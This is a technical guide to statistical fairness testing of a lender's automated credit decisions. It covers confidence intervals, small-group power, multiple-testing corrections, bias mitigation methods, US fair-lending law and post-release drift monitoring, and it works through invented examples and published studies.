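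A gate that uses intervals needs a rule for whether a model passes when the data are inconclusive. An ordinary significance test assumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, which suits an outside auditor who wants to prove discrimination. Singh and colleagues point out that internal auditors may prefer to reverse the test, so that the model fails unless the data show that it is fair enough. Statisticians call this an equivalence or non-inferiority test.

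Under the reversed test, the lender's new version would pass only if the lower end of the interval were at least 0.80. If the lender accepts a 5% chance of passing a version whose true ratio is exactly 0.80, the lower end is 0.801 and the release passes, but if it accepts only a 2.5% chance, the lower end is 0.794 and the release fails. The requirement should therefore fix the confidence level before anyone sees the results.

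Reversing the test protects applicants better but requires a lot of data. No model could pass it with data from the 61 heart patients, because the uncertainty alone is wider than the limit. The test needs about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that a fair model's gap is below 5 points.

Comparing the new version with the live one takes much less data, because the lender can run both on the same applications. Suppose the two versions reach different decisions for 60 of the 2,000 people in group B. Chance can then move the measured change in group B's selection rate by about 0.8 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points if the lender used two separate samples of 2,000 people.

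### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose 19 of a subgroup's 50 applicants get an offer, a selection rate of 38%, compared with 50% for the 4,000 people in the reference group. The impact ratio is 0.76. The difference isn't statistically significant, since the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 point in the subgroup's favour to 25 points against it. A report of "no significant difference" would be accurate, but it would hide that the data are also compatible with very serious discrimination.

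In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) studied this problem using synthetic patients. They had created the disparities themselves, so they knew which ones were real. Their benchmark covers 16 diseases and 15 characteristics such as income, race and insurance, plus three combinations of characteristics. Dividing the test patients by these produced 78 subgroups with a median size of 308. Fifty-four subgroups had fewer than 500 people, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. By the formula above, the smallest gap in selection rates that a test could reliably detect between two groups of 308 is about 11 points. Comparing error rates would require more people.

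In Roy and colleagues' benchmark, the equalized odds difference between age groups averaged 0.11 but wasn't significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had so few patients with the disease that the test could reliably detect only a gap of 0.33 or more. Roy and colleagues conclude that the lack of significance doesn't show equal treatment by age. They recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to every measured one. The measured gap was smaller than the detectable minimum for 12 of the 15 characteristics.

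Two columns in the paper's guide to sample sizes disagree. For 1,000 people per group, one column gives a 15% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05, while the other gives 0.046 as the smallest detectable gap, which would normally mean an 80% chance of detecting it. The text also says 8,000 people per group are enough for 80% power, but the table gives 73%. The power column fits a calculation in which only about one patient in six has the disease, so true positive rates depend on a sixth of each group. Getting the required 1,570 people with the disease then takes about 9,400 patients per group. The other column seems to count everyone. Anyone planning a test should use the formula with their own rates instead of copying either column.

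### Small groups

FAIR-01 tests only subgroups with at least 200 people, which is a reasonable minimum for the test's limit. Against a large reference group with a 50% selection rate, a subgroup of 200 gives about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, which corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.80. But the minimum excludes the smallest groups from testing, so the gate should list them as "not tested" and not count them as passing.

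The lender can enlarge a small group by running the new version on older applications as well. Averaging results from several releases is a poor substitute, because each result describes a different model and the same applicants may appear in more than one. If a subgroup has 50 people in the latest 10,000 applications, the lender needs about 40,000 applications to reach 200. At 500 applications a week, that means going back about a year and a half, and the applicant pool may have changed in that time.

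*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for testing the gap between a subgroup's selection rate and everyone else's. If the subgroup and the rest each contain at least 30 approved and 30 rejected people, the method uses a Wald test, which compares the gap with its standard error. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, updates that assumption with the observed counts, and simulates many plausible values of the gap. It then reports a violation if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero.

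The calculation also shows when a group is too small for the method to find discrimination, whatever the group's results. If half of all applicants are rejected, the method finds discrimination in a group of ten only if at least nine are rejected. If 90% of all applicants are rejected, the method can't find discrimination in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if everyone in it is rejected. Ferrara and colleagues call the range below this minimum size the "no-power" zone.

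Researchers compared their method with a fixed limit of 0.1 on two public datasets, using 20 random splits of each. For one small group in the COMPAS data on reoffending, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half the splits, depending on which people were in the test data, while the new method consistently found too little evidence. For one large group in census data on income, the new method detected a smaller gap that the fixed limit missed.

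The method is better at describing uncertainty than at deciding releases. It tests whether the gap is exactly zero, so a large lender would fail over a trivial difference, while a large gap for a small group might not trigger a failure. Ferrara's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the no-power zone as a limit on what an audit can resolve, which is a good reason not to treat a result there as a pass. The lender could use the method's intervals but compare them with FAIR-01's limit instead of zero.

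### Many groups at once

Testing more groups increases the number of false alarms. If the lender runs 20 independent significance tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a completely fair flow has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

Another problem here is that FAIR-01 compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Suppose the flow approves half of every subgroup in the long run, and the lender tests 20 subgroups of 200 people each. By chance, the highest rate will typically be about 57% and the lowest about 43%, a ratio of roughly 0.77. The flow would usually fail even though it treats every subgroup equally. Comparing each small subgroup with everyone else, as Ferrara and colleagues do, removes most of this effect.

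The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap counts only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.25% of the time. This keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%, but it raises the number of people needed to detect a 5-point gap from 1,570 to about 2,990 per group.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Roy and colleagues use, is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the third with 0.0075, and so on. It then flags every result up to the last one that falls within its limit. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and all the others are above 0.05, it flags three groups, whereas Bonferroni flags only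 the first. The drawback is that about 5% of flagged groups, on average, may be false alarms. This is usually a sensible trade-off for a lender that investigates each flagged group before acting.

These corrections suit tests that look for unfairness. When a release passes only if tests show near-equality for every group, adding groups makes a fair release more likely to fail without making it easier for an unfair one to pass. For a subgroup of 200 that receives equal treatment, the test has about a 92% chance of showing that the ratio is above 0.80. With 20 such subgroups tested independently, a fair release would pass only about one time in five. The lender should therefore require proof of near-equality for a few large groups chosen in advance, and use corrected significance tests to look for problems in the rest.

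### A third result

A gate that can return only "pass" or "fail" has to treat missing evidence as one or the other. The lender can avoid this by adding an "undecided" result to FAIR-01:

```yaml
uncertainty:
  confidence: 95%, two-sided
  must_prove: [group, sex]
  search_for_problems: [group x sex]
  pass: whole interval at or above 0.80
  block: whole interval below 0.80
  otherwise: undecided
when_undecided:
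  first: add older applications, up to 24 months
  then: fair-lending officer decides, with written reason
```

The result for the new version is undecided, with an interval of 0.79 to 0.89. If the lender adds another 10,000 applications and the ratio stays at 0.84, the interval narrows to between 0.81 and 0.87. The release then passes but still needs a review because its ratio is below 0.90.

When the result for a group remains undecided, the officer has to weigh two risks. Releasing the new version may harm people whose group is too small for the test to detect the harm reliably. Blocking it keeps the live version, which may treat the same people worse and has no better evidence behind it. The most useful information at this point often comes from comparing the two versions and reading the individual files. The officer should also set a date to repeat the test, when more people from the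 group will have applied.

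## Finding the cause of a failed test and correcting it

When a release gate blocks a new version, the lender knows that its offers differ too much between groups, but not why. Collecting more data, correcting labels and changing a threshold fix different problems, so the lender has to find the cause before it chooses a correction.

### Confirming the result and finding the component

An engineer should start by rerunning the test with the recorded data, code and seeds, and checking that the group labels come from the same source as last time. The engineer should then check the group sizes, because a tiny group can produce an alarming result by itself. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the worst possible value, for a model that predicts reoffending. The test data covered 1,235 people, but only seven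 were Asian and one was Native American. Without the groups of fewer than 30 people, the difference was 0.296.

If the failure is real, replaying logged cases with one component replaced at a time shows where the gap arises. If the previous version passed, it may be quicker to undo the changes made since then one by one. For example, if the impact ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.78 and restoring the old settings file brings it back to 0.83, the settings explain most of the fall. If undoing every change makes no difference, the applicants have probably changed.

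### Separating the causes

Suppose the search leads to the credit model. In an invented test on 1,000 people from each group, the model approves 70% of group A and 55.2% of group B. As in the first example, 80% of A and 60% of B would repay, and the model approves 30% of the non-repayers in both groups. But it now approves only 72% of B's repayers, compared with 80% of A's. If it approved 80% of B's repayers, B's overall approval rate would be 60%. So 10 points of the 14.8-point gap come from the difference in repayment, and 4.8 points come from the model approving a smaller share of B's repayers.

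The lender can then test the possible causes separately:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data on group B | Train on 500, 1,000 and then all 1,400 of B's loans | Errors for B are still falling at the end |
| Biased outcomes in old records | Recalculate defaults from payment dates, with one definition for everyone | B's default rate falls by more than A's |
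| Proxy variable | Retrain without the input | The gap narrows and defaults barely change |
| Approval threshold | Recalculate the selection rates at nearby thresholds | The gap changes sharply |
| Real difference in repayment | Compare borrowers who had the same loan terms, with one definition of default | The difference remains |

Biased outcomes are easy to miss because they look like facts. If staff gave late payers in group A an extra month before recording a default but gave those in group B no extra time, the model would learn to overestimate group B's risk.

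A real difference in repayment between groups is the hardest cause to establish. The people a lender approved may not resemble those it refused, and higher interest rates charged to one group may explain part of the difference. Several causes can operate at once, and the lender should not assume a real difference just because the other checks found nothing.

### Changing the data, the threshold or the process

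The corrections with the least legal risk apply the same rule to every applicant. One is to collect better data. To learn how declined applicants would have repaid, the lender can approve a random sample of those just below the threshold. Suppose it lends $3,000 to each of 200 such people and 40% default. If it recovers nothing from the defaulters and earns $1,000 in interest from each of the others, the experiment costs $120,000. It also harms the defaulters, who end up with a debt they couldn't afford.

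Better data can also mean a more accurate version of an existing input. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of gross income, which understates what older applicants can afford because some of their income is not taxable. Adjusting income for tax reduces that disadvantage and gives a more accurate measure of ability to pay.

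The threshold may also be wrong for everyone. Gillis and colleagues derive the most profitable one for a simple loan. If the lender loses L when a borrower defaults and earns R when a borrower repays, it should approve anyone whose probability of repayment is at least

L ÷ (L + R).

A $3,000 loan that earns $1,000 if repaid breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.75. Suppose a manager years ago set the approval threshold at 0.80, and 4% of group A and 9% of group B score between 0.75 and 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 for everyone raises the selection rates from 60% and 54% to 64% and 63%, so the impact ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.98. The lender should also earn more, although total defaults will rise. This calculation works only if the scores are close to true repayment probabilities.

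If another component caused the gap, the lender may not need to change the model. For example, the two-year address rule rejects about 1,080 of every 10,000 applicants. Staff could instead accept two years of rent receipts from any address. Checking the receipts at 20 minutes per file would take about 360 hours for every 10,000 applicants. The lender would also need a trial to find out how well the credit model predicts repayment for the applicants this change lets through.

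### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, changes how much each past loan counts in training. It gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated:

weight = (share of loans in the group × share of loans with the outcome) ÷ share of loans with both.

Suppose the lender has 10,000 past loans, 20% of them in group B, with repayment rates of 80% in group A and 60% in group B. Overall, 76% of borrowers repaid. Repaid loans in group B make up 12% of all loans, so their weight is (0.20 × 0.76) ÷ 0.12, or 1.27.

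| Group and outcome | Loans | Weight | Weighted loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 6,400 | 0.95 | 6,080 |
| A, defaulted | 1,600 | 1.20 | 1,920 |
| B, repaid | 1,200 | 1.27 | 1,520 |
| B, defaulted | 800 | 0.60 | 480 |

After weighting, the repayment rate is 76% in each group, so the model is less likely to treat proxies for group B as signs of risk. The method works with any training algorithm that accepts weights.

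Using these weights means assuming equal repayment rates without measuring them. If biased records caused the whole difference, the weights are the right correction. If B's true rate was 70%, they overcorrect, and if it was 60%, the model may overestimate B's chances of repaying and approve more people who then default. Reweighting also doesn't guarantee the size of the gap in the finished model's decisions, so the lender has to run the release tests again. Amsterdam used reweighting on its welfare-fraud model.

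### Training under a fairness constraint

Another approach is to make the gap part of what the training algorithm tries to minimise, for example

error rate + λ × gap in selection rates,

where λ sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model has an error rate of 12% and a gap of 10 points, and another has an error rate of 13% and a gap of 4 points. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.130 and 0.134, so the algorithm prefers the more accurate model. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.140 and 0.138, and it prefers the one with the smaller gap. The choice changes at λ = 1/6, where one extra point of error is worth six points of gap.

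Gaps between groups in yes-or-no decisions are hard to minimise directly, so researchers have developed several indirect methods. Exponentiated gradient reduction trains a series of ordinary models, adjusting the penalty for each kind of mistake until the combination meets the fairness constraint. The result is a randomised model, which uses one of its component models, chosen at random, for each decision. Gillis and colleagues reject such models for lending because an applicant who was refused could get a loan by applying again. Adversarial training adds a second model that predicts each person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model whenever the second is correct.

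Peng, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems*, build fairness into the training of decision trees. An ordinary tree splits the data wherever this best separates the outcomes, such as repayers from defaulters. Theirs also favours splits that leave the protected groups mixed within each branch. Using census data on income, they trained 20 trees with different weights on the two aims. For five of the trees, any other tree that scored better on accuracy or fairness scored worse on the other. Their method averages the predictions of such trees instead of choosing one.

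Peng and colleagues also cite a comparison of 17 correction methods in which none gave the best trade-off in every case. A lender therefore has to try several on its own data. Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) describe Aequitas Flow, an open-source tool that runs 15 methods through the same steps and plots each model's fairness against its performance. The lender's managers still have to decide which trade-off to accept.

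### Choosing among equally accurate models

Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still approve different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. A lender can therefore sometimes narrow a gap just by training several models and choosing carefully among them, as FAIR-01 requires with its 20 candidates.

Multiplicity matters in disparate impact cases because a plaintiff can win even after a lender has shown a business need, by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for them.

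Gillis and colleagues built an exact search for one family of models, those that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. It looks for the smallest gap without letting either error rate rise above the existing model's, and it can sometimes prove that no better model of this type exists. They ran 18 audits, covering three public datasets, two types of existing model and three business scenarios. Every audit found an alternative, and the gain held up on new data in 15 of them. In one, the gap in wrongful refusals fell from 13.9 points to 3.3 while both overall error rates fell slightly. (The groups there were people with and without much credit history, which is not a protected characteristic.)

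Some of the other gains look implausibly large. On a German dataset of 1,000 people, the search used 56 inputs and data from only about 200 people. Among those who repaid, one alternative model wrongly refused nobody, while the existing model wrongly refused 36%. This suggests that the search overfitted to those 200 people.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show why this problem also affects the legal definition. Given enough freedom, someone can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no gap between groups on another by memorising the people in both. They conclude that a court should ask how an alternative is likely to perform on new applicants, which requires judgement as well as measurement.

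When repayment rates differ between groups, a lender could still have a model with no gap in approval rates that is as accurate as its current one, though lenders might argue otherwise. Suppose we score a model by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In the first example, with 1,000 people in each group, a perfect model scores 1 but has a 20-point gap. The way to remove that gap that lowers the score least is to refuse 200 of group A's 800 repayers. There are 1,400 repayers in both groups combined, so the score falls by 200 ÷ 1,400, to 0.86. The lender's actual model scores only 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. However, the lender may not have the inputs it would need to build a model with no gap that scores at least 0.50.

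In practice, simple searches for fairer models produce small gains. Laufer and colleagues retrained models 100 times with different random choices, picked the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of people, and measured that version's gap on another set. On US census data, the gap shrank by 0.6 to 4.5 points. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression, a simpler model, became less useful. On the German data, no reduction was statistically significant.

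The model with the smallest measured gap among many candidates usually looks fairer than it is, partly because of random error. If 20 models are equally fair and each measured gap has an independent error of about 1 point, the best will look about 2 points better than it is. FAIR-01 should therefore use one set of applications to choose the model and another, from different people, to test it. A company searching in good faith will still sometimes discard a model that later turns out to be fairer, so Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing companies for that alone.

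### How long to search, and at what cost

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when a lender can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. It responds to the criticism that a duty to search has no natural end, since one more model might always be better. The lender states what a model costs to train and how much it values narrowing the gap, and stops when the expected gain from another model is worth less than the cost of training it. If training costs $500 and the lender values each point of narrowing at $10,000, it stops once the expected gain is below 0.05 points. The paper's algorithm uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that gain, and the lender could show this limit to a court.

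On public credit and housing datasets, after about 60 models, each new one added a gain of only hundredths of a percent. In several cases, this happened after fewer than 10. This answers the objection as it applies to retraining, but the guarantee covers only repeats of the same training procedure. A lender that stops after 60 versions of one model may have missed a larger gain from different inputs, so the 20 candidates in FAIR-01 should differ in more than their random seeds.

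How much accuracy a lender must give up is less settled. Hays and colleagues point out that the US housing department said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative.

Practice varies just as widely. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US lending. Most of those who described their search methods said their firms mainly removed one input at a time and retrained. Participants generally thought this no longer worked for complex models. A few firms trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the best. Others accepted no loss of performance, and one participant objected that these firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% to 5% before retraining it.

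Many lenders also keep group data away from the people who build the models. An engineer at one firm said builders were told to change a model but not allowed to see the analysis showing what was wrong with it. Another institution lets builders run an automatic bias estimate but limits how often, in case repeated runs reveal applicants' race. This separation makes it harder to build fairness in from the start. Black and colleagues report that some firms now let a designated person in the modelling team run the tests.

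Participants said that fear of regulators' examinations drove this work more than lawsuits did. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so lenders outside the mortgage market may now search less. Searching can still be worthwhile without legal pressure, because if two models earn the same profit, the lender gives up no profit by choosing the one with the smaller gap.

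### Group-specific thresholds and the law

The most direct correction is to set a separate approval threshold for each group. In the first example, the model approves 700 of 1,000 people in group A and 600 in group B. Lowering B's threshold until the model approves 700 people in B removes the gap in selection rates. Suppose 60 of the 100 extra borrowers would repay. B's true positive rate then rises from 80% to 90%, and its false positive rate from 30% to 40%, so the model no longer satisfies equalized odds. The share of B's approved borrowers who repay falls from 80% to 77%.

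In US lending, using different score cut-offs by race or sex is probably unlawful. Two applicants with the same score would get different decisions because of their group, which is disparate treatment, and the new Regulation B still prohibits that. In hiring, Title VII has explicitly barred employers since 1991 from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

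A correction that uses race or gender may be illegal even when it is meant to make a model fairer. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men less profitable than loans to women. Adding race and gender to the risk model would correct its errors but, according to the audit, would also violate fair lending law. The correction would presumably have made loans more expensive for Black borrowers, so the ban on using race can also protect the groups that fairness corrections are meant to help.

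US law allows special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. But the April 2026 rule placed new conditions and limits on them, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

The legal position is less clear for methods that use group labels only in development, such as reweighting and constrained training. Many lenders avoid these methods, even though the finished model may never use an applicant's group as an input. Black and colleagues think lenders are wrong to treat every use of group labels in development as disparate treatment. Some compliance departments have approved using group data only to choose among models that engineers have already trained. The lender should get legal advice before going further.

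### One threshold method on eight datasets

Narla's study tested group-specific thresholds by applying ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the Fairlearn library, to models in eight evaluations and measuring the demographic parity difference before and after. Each evaluation used two or three types of model, giving 21 pairs of model and dataset.

| Evaluation | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
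|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| Income (US census) | Race | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| Law school | Race | 0.329 → 0.011 | Not tested | 0.351 → 0.030 |
| Law school, second version | Race | 0.329 → 0.010 | 0.336 → 0.012 | 0.342 → 0.014 |
| Student results | Sex | 0.212 → 0.010 | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.237 → 0.215 |
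| Health care use | Race | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.092 → 0.013 |
| Lending Club loans | Income band | 0.018 → 0.019 | Not tested | 0.024 → 0.018 |
| Farm business loans | Business type | 0.005 → 0.016 | Not tested | 0.009 → 0.031 |

The method narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 pairs that began above 0.2 and widened it in 3 of the 4 that began below 0.05. The two law school evaluations use the same data, and counting them once changes the 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12. Narla suggests checking the size of the gap before applying the method.

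The five failures among the large gaps came from problems of measurement or method. Four involved groups of fewer than 30 people in the test data. In the reoffending data, the results after correction were 5/7, 5/7 and 4/7, as you would expect when comparing one Native American defendant with seven Asian defendants. When Narla left out the small groups, the gap narrowed for all six models in the reoffending and income data but stayed above 0.1 for five of them.

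The fifth failure was the random forest for student results. Narla had chosen its thresholds using the same records that trained it. A random forest almost memorises its training records, so its scores for the people in them are far more certain than its scores for new people. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363. The same change fixed the random forest for health care use. It made the improvements smaller for the other two types of model. A lender should still use separate records, because good results on training data may not hold for new applicants.

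The evidence that the method harms models with small gaps is weak. All four pairs come from two lending datasets, where the groups compared are not defined by race or sex. One of the three increases, from 0.018 to 0.019, is too small to distinguish from chance. The largest was 2.2 points.

Narla also found that results changed between identical runs, even with a fixed seed for every model. ThresholdOptimizer makes some decisions at random to meet its target exactly, and nobody had set a seed for it. Setting one made the results repeatable but didn't remove the randomness from the decisions, so a lender using the tool would still refuse some applicants by chance.

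### Reading the rates behind a passed test

In the Lending Club data, the gradient boosting model at first predicted default 2.78 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, an almost perfect result. The rates behind it are much less reassuring. (The starting rates are approximate and follow from the reported gap and ratio.)

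| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-income quarter, predicted to default | 3.7% | About 40% |
| Highest-income quarter, predicted to default | 1.3% | About 40% |
| Ratio | 2.78 | 0.97 |

Only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. After the correction, a lender that refused everyone the model flagged would refuse two in five applicants instead of almost none, and low-income applicants would be about ten times as likely to be refused as before. The original model's impact ratio, measured by approvals, was about 0.98, so it would have passed FAIR-01 without correction.

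The jump also reflects a change in what the models were optimized for. The original models used a standard threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer was set to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of defaulters and repayers classified correctly. This gives the smaller group of defaulters as much weight as all the repayers, so the model flags many more people. Narla didn't test the new objective without the fairness constraint, so the study can't separate the two effects. The same uncertainty applies to the reported accuracy losses, which reached 16 percentage points in one law school model.

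A release report should therefore show the ratio alongside each group's selection rate and error rates before and after a correction. The lender's regression test would also have stopped this model, because the test fails any version that newly refuses more than 5% of a group.

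## Monitoring fairness after release

Release tests replay past applications, so they can't show how a decision flow will treat future applicants. A flow that passed every test can become unfair even if nobody edits its code. Researchers call this fairness drift. The lender therefore has to keep measuring fairness after release and decide in advance what it will do when the figures get worse.

### How a fair system becomes unfair

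The most common reason is probably that the applicants change. In the first example, the credit model approves 80% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in both groups, and 60% of group B would repay. Suppose a large employer closes in an area where many group B applicants live, and the share who would repay falls to 50%. If the model still approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rates, B's selection rate falls from 60% to 55% and the impact ratio from 0.86 to 0.79. That is just below FAIR-01's limit, although the model still satisfies equalized odds.

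*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that this split holds generally. When only the outcome rates change, an unchanged model's demographic parity can drift while some other measures stay exactly the same. The proof assumes that repayers' applications in each group still resemble those of earlier repayers. If the closure also changed people's recorded incomes, the error rates could change too.

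A fixed threshold can also become unsuitable when applicants' scores change. In the earlier threshold example, 4% of group A and 9% of group B scored between 0.75 and 0.80. If a downturn lowers everyone's score by 0.05 and the threshold stays at 0.75, these people would no longer be approved. The selection rates would drop from 64% and 63% to 60% and 54%, and the ratio between them from 0.98 to 0.90. Huang and colleagues suggest that software could adjust thresholds automatically using reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. The thresholds would then track changes in applicants' scores, but each new threshold would apply to real people before anyone had tested it.

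Sometimes a fairness measure worsens because a supplier changes its data. Suppose the company that provides address data starts recording an unknown address history as 0 months instead of leaving it blank. The eligibility rule used to let blanks through, but now it rejects these applicants as newcomers. If this affects 3% of the group A applicants who reach the rule and 9% of those in group B, group A's pass rate falls from 90% to 87% and group B's falls from 82% to 73%. The step's impact ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.84.

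Drift can also make a system fairer. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, values homes for property tax and updates each area's values every three years. Cheaper homes in its southern suburbs had long been over-assessed relative to expensive ones. In 2017, the ratio of assessed value to sale price fell by about 0.46% for each 1% increase in price. Prices then rose much faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods than in the most expensive ones. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) found that the 0.46% fall shrank to 0.38% while the 2017 values were still in force. Liu concludes that market changes, rather than fixed dates, should determine when audits happen. A lender could rerun FAIR-01 whenever unemployment or interest rates move by a set amount, as well as on fixed dates.

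### Which signals arrive first

| Signal | When the lender has it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's share of applications and of missing values | Same day | A faulty data feed, or a change in who applies |
| Pass rates at each automated step | Same day | A rule or threshold that no longer fits |
| Selection rates for final offers | Within days, after manual review | A change in the outcome FAIR-01 covers |
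| Missed early payments | One to six months after the loan | Early signs of a change in repayment |
| Default rates | A year or more after the loan | Whether approvals were equally accurate across groups |

All of these need group labels, and if the lender estimates them, a new source of labels can look like drift.

The wait for outcomes can be long. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replays the COMPAS data in date order to simulate live monitoring. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so nobody can confirm a false positive for two years. After that, the gap between Black and white defendants became clear in less than a month.

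Defaults also become known sooner than full repayments. A borrower with a 12-month loan can default in month three but can't finish repaying on schedule until month 12. If the lender counts only loans with a known outcome, nearly all the early results will be defaults. It should compare loans of the same age, for instance by calculating the share of borrowers in each group who are behind on payments after six months.

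### Outcomes the lender never sees

A lender never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, which is known as the selective-labels problem. In the first example, the lender approved 600 of 1,000 people in group B, and 480 of them repaid. To calculate the true positive rate, it also needs to know how many of the 400 it declined would have repaid. The rate is 100% if none of them would have and 55% if all of them would have. The range for group A is 68% to 100%, so the lender can't tell from its own records which group it treats better by this measure.

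Lenders often fill the gap with reject inference. They train a model on approved borrowers, use it to guess whether declined applicants would have repaid, and add these guesses to the data. This makes the data look more like the full set of applicants, but Huang and colleagues warn that it can magnify existing bias. If an earlier lender charged group B predatory rates, more of the group's approved borrowers defaulted, and the model will underestimate how likely the group's declined applicants were to repay.

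Suppose 120 of the 400 declined applicants in group B would have repaid, but the model predicts only 80. The next credit model is then trained on data in which 56% of group B repays, instead of 60%. The error also distorts the fairness test. Because 480 approved applicants in group B repaid, the group's true positive rate appears to be 480 ÷ 560, or 86%, when it is 80%. If group A's rate is also 80% and the predictions for that group are correct, the lender will wrongly conclude that it favours group B by 6 points.

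*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) proposes a more careful version that uses one type of model to label declined applicants and another to score new ones, so that the second is less likely to amplify the first's mistakes. The labelling model is a simple logistic regression, which gives better-calibrated probabilities and works better for people unlike those in the training data. The method keeps only high-confidence labels, and adds more defaulters than repayers because declined applicants are riskier on average. This needs care if many declined applicants belong to group B, because the added defaults could fall mainly in that group. The labels are still guesses, and the lender can check them only by approving some applicants at random, as described earlier.

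### Feedback loops

A released model's decisions affect the data used to retrain it. Suppose the credit model gives people who recently changed jobs a 70% chance of repaying, when 85% of them would. With a threshold of 75%, the lender declines them all and never discovers the mistake, because it has no repayment data for them. If the model instead overestimated their chances, the lender would approve them, see the defaults and correct the next version. Retraining therefore fixes mistakes in applicants' favour more reliably than mistakes against them. If job changers are more common in group B, the resulting gap between groups can last through many versions of the model.

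Proxy variables can enter in the same way. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which minority borrowers were more often encouraged to apply for FHA loans, a type of government-insured mortgage that can cost more. Once those loans are in the lender's records, a retrained model can use loan type as a proxy for race. Random approvals weaken both loops because they produce outcomes for loans that the model didn't select.

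### Choosing an alert rule

The lender receives about 500 applications a week, 400 from group A and 100 from group B. With selection rates near 50%, chance alone can move the weekly gap between the groups' rates by about 11 percentage points either way, so an alert rule has to separate real changes from noise.

SageMaker Clarify, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), evaluates each time window separately. In an example from AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, the user allows a gap between −0.1 and 0.1 and checks it every two days. Clarify calculates a confidence interval for each window and raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range. This prevents many false alarms, but windows with little data produce very wide intervals. In two days the lender would receive only about 29 applications from group B, and the measured gap would have to reach about 28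 percentage points to trigger an alert.

A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. Narla uses one that allows a gap of 0.1, the common research convention, plus a slack of 0.01 to absorb minor variation. Each week's calculation is

new sum = old sum + gap − 0.11, or zero if the result is negative,

and the monitor raises an alert when the sum exceeds 0.1.

| Week | Gap | Gap − 0.11 | Sum |
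|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The alert comes in week six. Clarify's rule would not trigger an alert at any point on the same weekly data, because a single week's gap would have to exceed about 20 points. The sum was last at zero in week one, so the engineers can start looking for changes around then. The same method works for FAIR-01's impact ratio if the lender adds up how far each week's ratio falls below a chosen value.

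Noise can still cause false alarms in a cumulative sum. The next table gives approximate waiting times for the invented lender. An alert counts as a false alarm if the true gap is steady at 8 points, which is within the convention.

| Alert rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a 15-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly gap above 0.1 | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| Weekly 95% interval wholly above 0.1 | 17 months | 6 weeks |
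| Cumulative sum above 0.1 | 8 months | 3 weeks |
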